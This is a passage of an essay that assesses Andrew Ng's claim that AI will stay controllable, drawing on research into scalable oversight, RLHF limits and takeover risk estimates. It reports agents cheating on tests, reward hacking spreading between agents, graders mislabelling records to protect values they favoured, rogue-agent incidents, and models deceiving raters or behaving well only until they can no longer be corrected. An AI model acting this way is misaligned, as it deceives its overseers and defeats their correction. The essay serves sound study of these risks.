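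Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had good tests, so that an agent could check whether its repair had worked. They still had to exclude 2.4% of the runs because the agents cheated, for instance by secretly using test data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research without such tests, agents could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor other agents detect, and developers would wrongly believe that a model was safe.

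MIRI's memo argues that repairs of this kind do not give developers control. It says developers grow modern AI systems through automated training rather than designing them, so they can only patch particular faults by trial and error, without understanding the cause. It also says that a model that acts friendly may not be friendly underneath, and that more capable models deceive and manipulate more. One of its examples is xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's chief executive could not fix the model by adjusting its instructions.

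The research on Claude supports part of MIRI's argument. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test was a patch in MIRI's sense. But training on ethical advice improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the training, which would be surprising if developers could only fix one symptom at a time. MIRI's claim about capability looks weaker than it did, because most of its examples of deception come from models of 2024 and 2025, and AISI's later comparison found no clear trend. The memo's strongest point is that developers can see good behaviour in tests without knowing what produces it, and the falling rates don't change that.

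### Failure rates and total failures

Suppose that Ng is right about the rates, and agents really do fail less often on each task. The number of failures could still rise, because companies give agents far more to do. The expected number is simply

failures = number of tasks × failure rate per task

If agents carry out one million tasks a year and 1% go wrong, there are 10,000 failures. If, a few years later, engineers have cut the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, but the number of tasks has grown a hundredfold, to 100 million, there are 100,000 failures, ten times as many. These numbers are invented, but in general the total number of failures falls only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows.

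Ng could reply that the benefits have also grown a hundredfold. For harms that people can repair, that is a good reply. A business deciding whether to use an agent should compare the value of a typical task with its chance of going wrong, and the tenfold improvement is real. The reply is weaker for irreversible harm. If each task carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster, then ten million tasks carry a total chance of about 1%. Cut the chance per task tenfold and run a billion tasks, and the total rises to about 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

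The severity of incidents matters as well as their number, and it can grow as companies give their agents more access. AISI warns that harm could grow even if models don't cheat more often, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Public reports don't yet show whether the total number of incidents is rising. OpenAI disclosed six cases of its agents misbehaving in September 2026 and another four in October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company classed two of those four as critical, and it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. But Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) explains that the September cases were the first the company had reported under a new framework, so the growing list may partly reflect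 greater openness. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of misbehaving agents. About four fifths involve little or no lasting damage, and 3.4% involve severe harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from, so they also can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

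OpenAI says that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, created new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Ng's confidence rests on this cycle of failure and repair, which worked in this case but depends on people noticing the failure and still being able to undo the damage.

Failures may also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and most copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the tests in this section measure one agent at a time, so they could greatly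 underestimate the failure rate when a company runs hundreds of agents together.

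## Whether control of today's models will carry over to stronger ones

In his Senate statement, Ng estimated the probability of one way that AI could wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. He split it into three steps and multiplied his estimates for each. A leading AI system would have to go rogue and pick a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1%). Other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (less than 1%). The rogue system would also have to gain the means, such as nuclear weapons or the skill to manipulate people into using them (less than 1%). The result is one in 10 million.

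Ng called the calculation hypothetical. It is still useful, because anyone who thinks the danger is much greater has to say which figure is wrong. But the result depends heavily on the figures. The alternatives below illustrate this and are not forecasts.

| Step | Ng's figures | If leading systems share a flaw | Higher figures throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system goes rogue | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
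| Other systems fail to stop it | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| All three happen | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |

The last column gives a risk of 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Ng's.

Ng bases his 0.1% estimate largely on what present systems know about people's wishes, but the estimate covers a century. If companies release ten leading systems a year, that makes 1,000 systems, and each could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue for the total risk to stay at 0.1%. Even if the first 50 behaved perfectly, the risk per system could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ng needs another reason to think later systems will be so safe.

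Multiplying the figures is also correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Ng thinks other systems would probably catch a rogue because companies, academics and society are getting better at identifying AI risks. But if a leading system has gone rogue, its developer's training and testing have failed, and rival companies may rely on similar methods. A system that can fool its own developer is also likely to be better than most at fooling other monitors and getting hold of weapons. The middle column of figures allows for this, and its risk is 500 times higher than Ng's even though it keeps his 0.1%.

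Some evidence supports Ng on this point. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies have chosen quite different technical approaches to safeguards and to shaping a model's character. This variety makes it less likely that one flaw will affect every system.

### When people can't judge the answer

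Ng's 0.1% is easiest to defend if the methods that worked on chatbots will keep working on much stronger systems. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever denied this in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new OpenAI team for controlling superintelligence. They argued that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues separated the problems that better engineering could fix from those that come with the method. A company can reduce careless rating, for example, by paying raters to take more time. But Casper and colleagues consider two other problems fundamental: people can't evaluate very difficult work well, and a model can mislead them.

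Under the tuning formula, training can make wrong answers more common when raters can't see the mistakes. Suppose a company asks a model why its software keeps losing orders. The model gives a plain, correct explanation 80% of the time and a wrong but very convincing one 20% of the time. Raters can't see the mistake, so they score the convincing explanation +1 and the plain one +0.5. With β at 0.5, the wrong explanation has a weight of 0.20 × e^2, or about 1.48, and the correct one 0.80 × e^1, or about 2.17. Training therefore raises the wrong explanation's share from 20% to about 40%.

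If the raters had spotted the mistake and scored it −1, the same training would have cut its share to about 1%. So the same method can make a model more honest or less honest, depending on whether its mistakes fool the raters. In the discussion below *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), the alignment researcher Sam Marks pointed out that training will favour tricking the overseer only once a model is smart enough to do it well. Until then, clumsy deception gets a bad score, and each model may well be more honest than the last. This is a serious problem for Ng's projection, because a long run of real improvement could come just before a reversal.

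The main reply comes from research on *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI work that people can't judge unaided. In one method, debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person may be able to settle a question they couldn't have answered alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

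*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. It estimated how well oversight would work in a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. With a large gap in ability between the two ends of the chain (400 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess), the estimated success rate was about 52% in debate and about 10% when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code.

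The effect of training also depends on which mistakes an overseer misses. In the example of the lost orders, suppose an AI critic exposes half of the convincing mistakes, and raters score those −1. If the critic misses mistakes at random, a mistake scores 0 on average, and training cuts the share of wrong explanations from 20% to about 8%. If the critic always misses the same kind, training makes that kind more common, and the share of wrong explanations rises to about 26%. The Claude graders that mislabelled records to protect values they favoured were systematically wrong in this way.

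Irving says the leading companies all plan to combine scalable oversight, close monitoring, and training meant to give models a good character. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, and none of the companies' evidence comes from superintelligent systems.

### The case that control gets easier

Ng's projection has better support than he gives it. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, and argued that even superhuman AI would be much easier to control than people are. Parents can shape a child only through example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably decent. Developers can do far more with a neural network, because they can read and directly adjust every number inside it, choose all its inputs, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment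 exactly.

Pope and Belrose think that this would also get rid of secret plans. Training keeps changing the network to improve its performance, so they expect it to turn any part used to plot murder into something more useful. And since each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, they expect control to last "even to very high levels of capability." This is a stronger argument than pointing to past progress, because it explains why control would improve along with capability. The AI agents that found ways to train ten faults out of small models are an early example of AI helping people control other AI.

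Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, finds much of this plausible if developers keep training AI roughly as they train language models. But he expects them to switch to systems that keep learning as they work. Tests of such a system could quickly go out of date, because it changes whenever it learns, even from reading a newspaper. He also points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without their brain erasing it. Belrose replied that developers could include this continued learning in their experiments, and that the argument depends only on their being able to adjust the network directly.

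Pope and Belrose have so far been right about the kind of AI that developers would build, since the leading systems of late 2026 are still language models. But their argument about secret plans works only if a hidden plan lowers the model's score in training. If deceiving the raters raises the score, as in the example of the lost orders, the same training will make the model more likely to deceive them.

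Their argument about successive generations also depends on what "control" means. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher, distinguished models that share their developers' aims from models that are only monitored closely enough to do useful work without being able to cause a disaster. If each generation is of the first kind, developers can rely on it to help align the next. Models of the second kind might cooperate as long as people can check their work, then turn on people once the tasks become too hard to check, which is when developers would most need their help.

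Byrnes also objects that an easy method helps only if people use it. He expects some people to want an AI that is single-minded about winning a war or making money, and others to think precautions are unnecessary. He doesn't think anyone can consider this carefully and still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover as low as 1%. Some developers' agents cheat much more often than others', which suggests that this is a reasonable worry.

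### Airplanes, corporations and states

Airplanes support Ng's premise that control can be good enough without being perfect. But aviation became safe largely because investigators worked out what had failed in crashes and manufacturers changed the next airplane. Even when a crash killed everyone on board, other people could learn from it. In the worst AI failures, as *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* puts it, "you die if you get it wrong", and nobody can retrain the system and try again.

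The comparison still holds for failures that people survive, like the ones OpenAI turned into new tests. It is also reasonable to assume that airplanes will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, because a weak wing shows signs of cracking even without a full load of passengers. An optimist could add that AI will probably do the same, but an AI system that understands its situation might behave well for as long as people can correct it and badly afterwards. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the "King Lear problem", because Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters based only on how they behaved while he was still king.

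Aviation's safety record also owes something to regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count early aviation among the industries in which companies competed at the expense of safety. They argue that such competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own poor safety. That fits Ng's support for regulating applications of AI, but it means he can't credit airplane safety to engineering alone.

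Corporations and states are a closer match for the AI systems people worry about, because they pursue goals and can resist correction. They are also far more powerful than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. People have sometimes lost control of states, and millions have died as a result, but humanity has so far always recovered.

However, institutions depend on people, and a sufficiently capable AI system might not. A government that wants to do something monstrous needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. These people need food and a habitable planet as much as their victims do. They also work at human speed, which gives courts and rival states time to react.

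The comparison does show that weaker parties can restrain a stronger one if they divide power well. Irving hopes that AI systems could check one another in a similar way. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to call a vote, and waited until enough opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled rival could have exposed the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. This would work with AI only if at least some of the most capable systems reported the others' tricks instead of copying them.

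### What researchers expected in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

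In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow down. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he nevertheless considers current risks low, so he could accept nearly everything Ng says about today's models. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, as Ng's is, and there is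 no record of past AI takeovers to check it against.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) partly supports Ng, reporting that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it. But he warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in capability. He thinks the central difficulty is generalization, meaning whether a model will apply what it learned in training to very different situations.

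Irving saw a small example of this at Google DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to avoid racist remarks, mostly while it answered factual questions. They then taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horrible poems about racism. Pachocki describes a more recent security incident in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training should have taught them to respect. He also warns that a model with generally good values can learn to bend them if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals.

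Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He works at a leading company, so his call for mandatory safety standards fits Ng's suspicion that the industry wants to shape regulation. But he also wants companies, including his own, to slow down voluntarily, and his argument about generalization doesn't depend on his motives.

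The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI will kill everyone, but he does not share Ng's confidence in training. He writes that none of the safety research sponsored by "Doomers" has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. His objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. This supports Ng's low figure for a rogue system gaining the means, but not his 0.1% for a system going rogue. It is also a weaker reply to Christiano, because people could survive a takeover and still lose control permanently.

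Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what an AI system has the power to do, so that safety depends less on its values. They recommend giving it only the access a task requires, adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and using simpler, more reliable systems to monitor more capable ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They also argue that organizations hand over important decisions only to systems that have done well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory.

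This is a good argument as long as people decide what an AI system can reach. Pachocki says that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. An agent that can do that doesn't have to earn its access through years of good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Pachocki agrees that they should, but thinks they have only a "narrow window" to do it.
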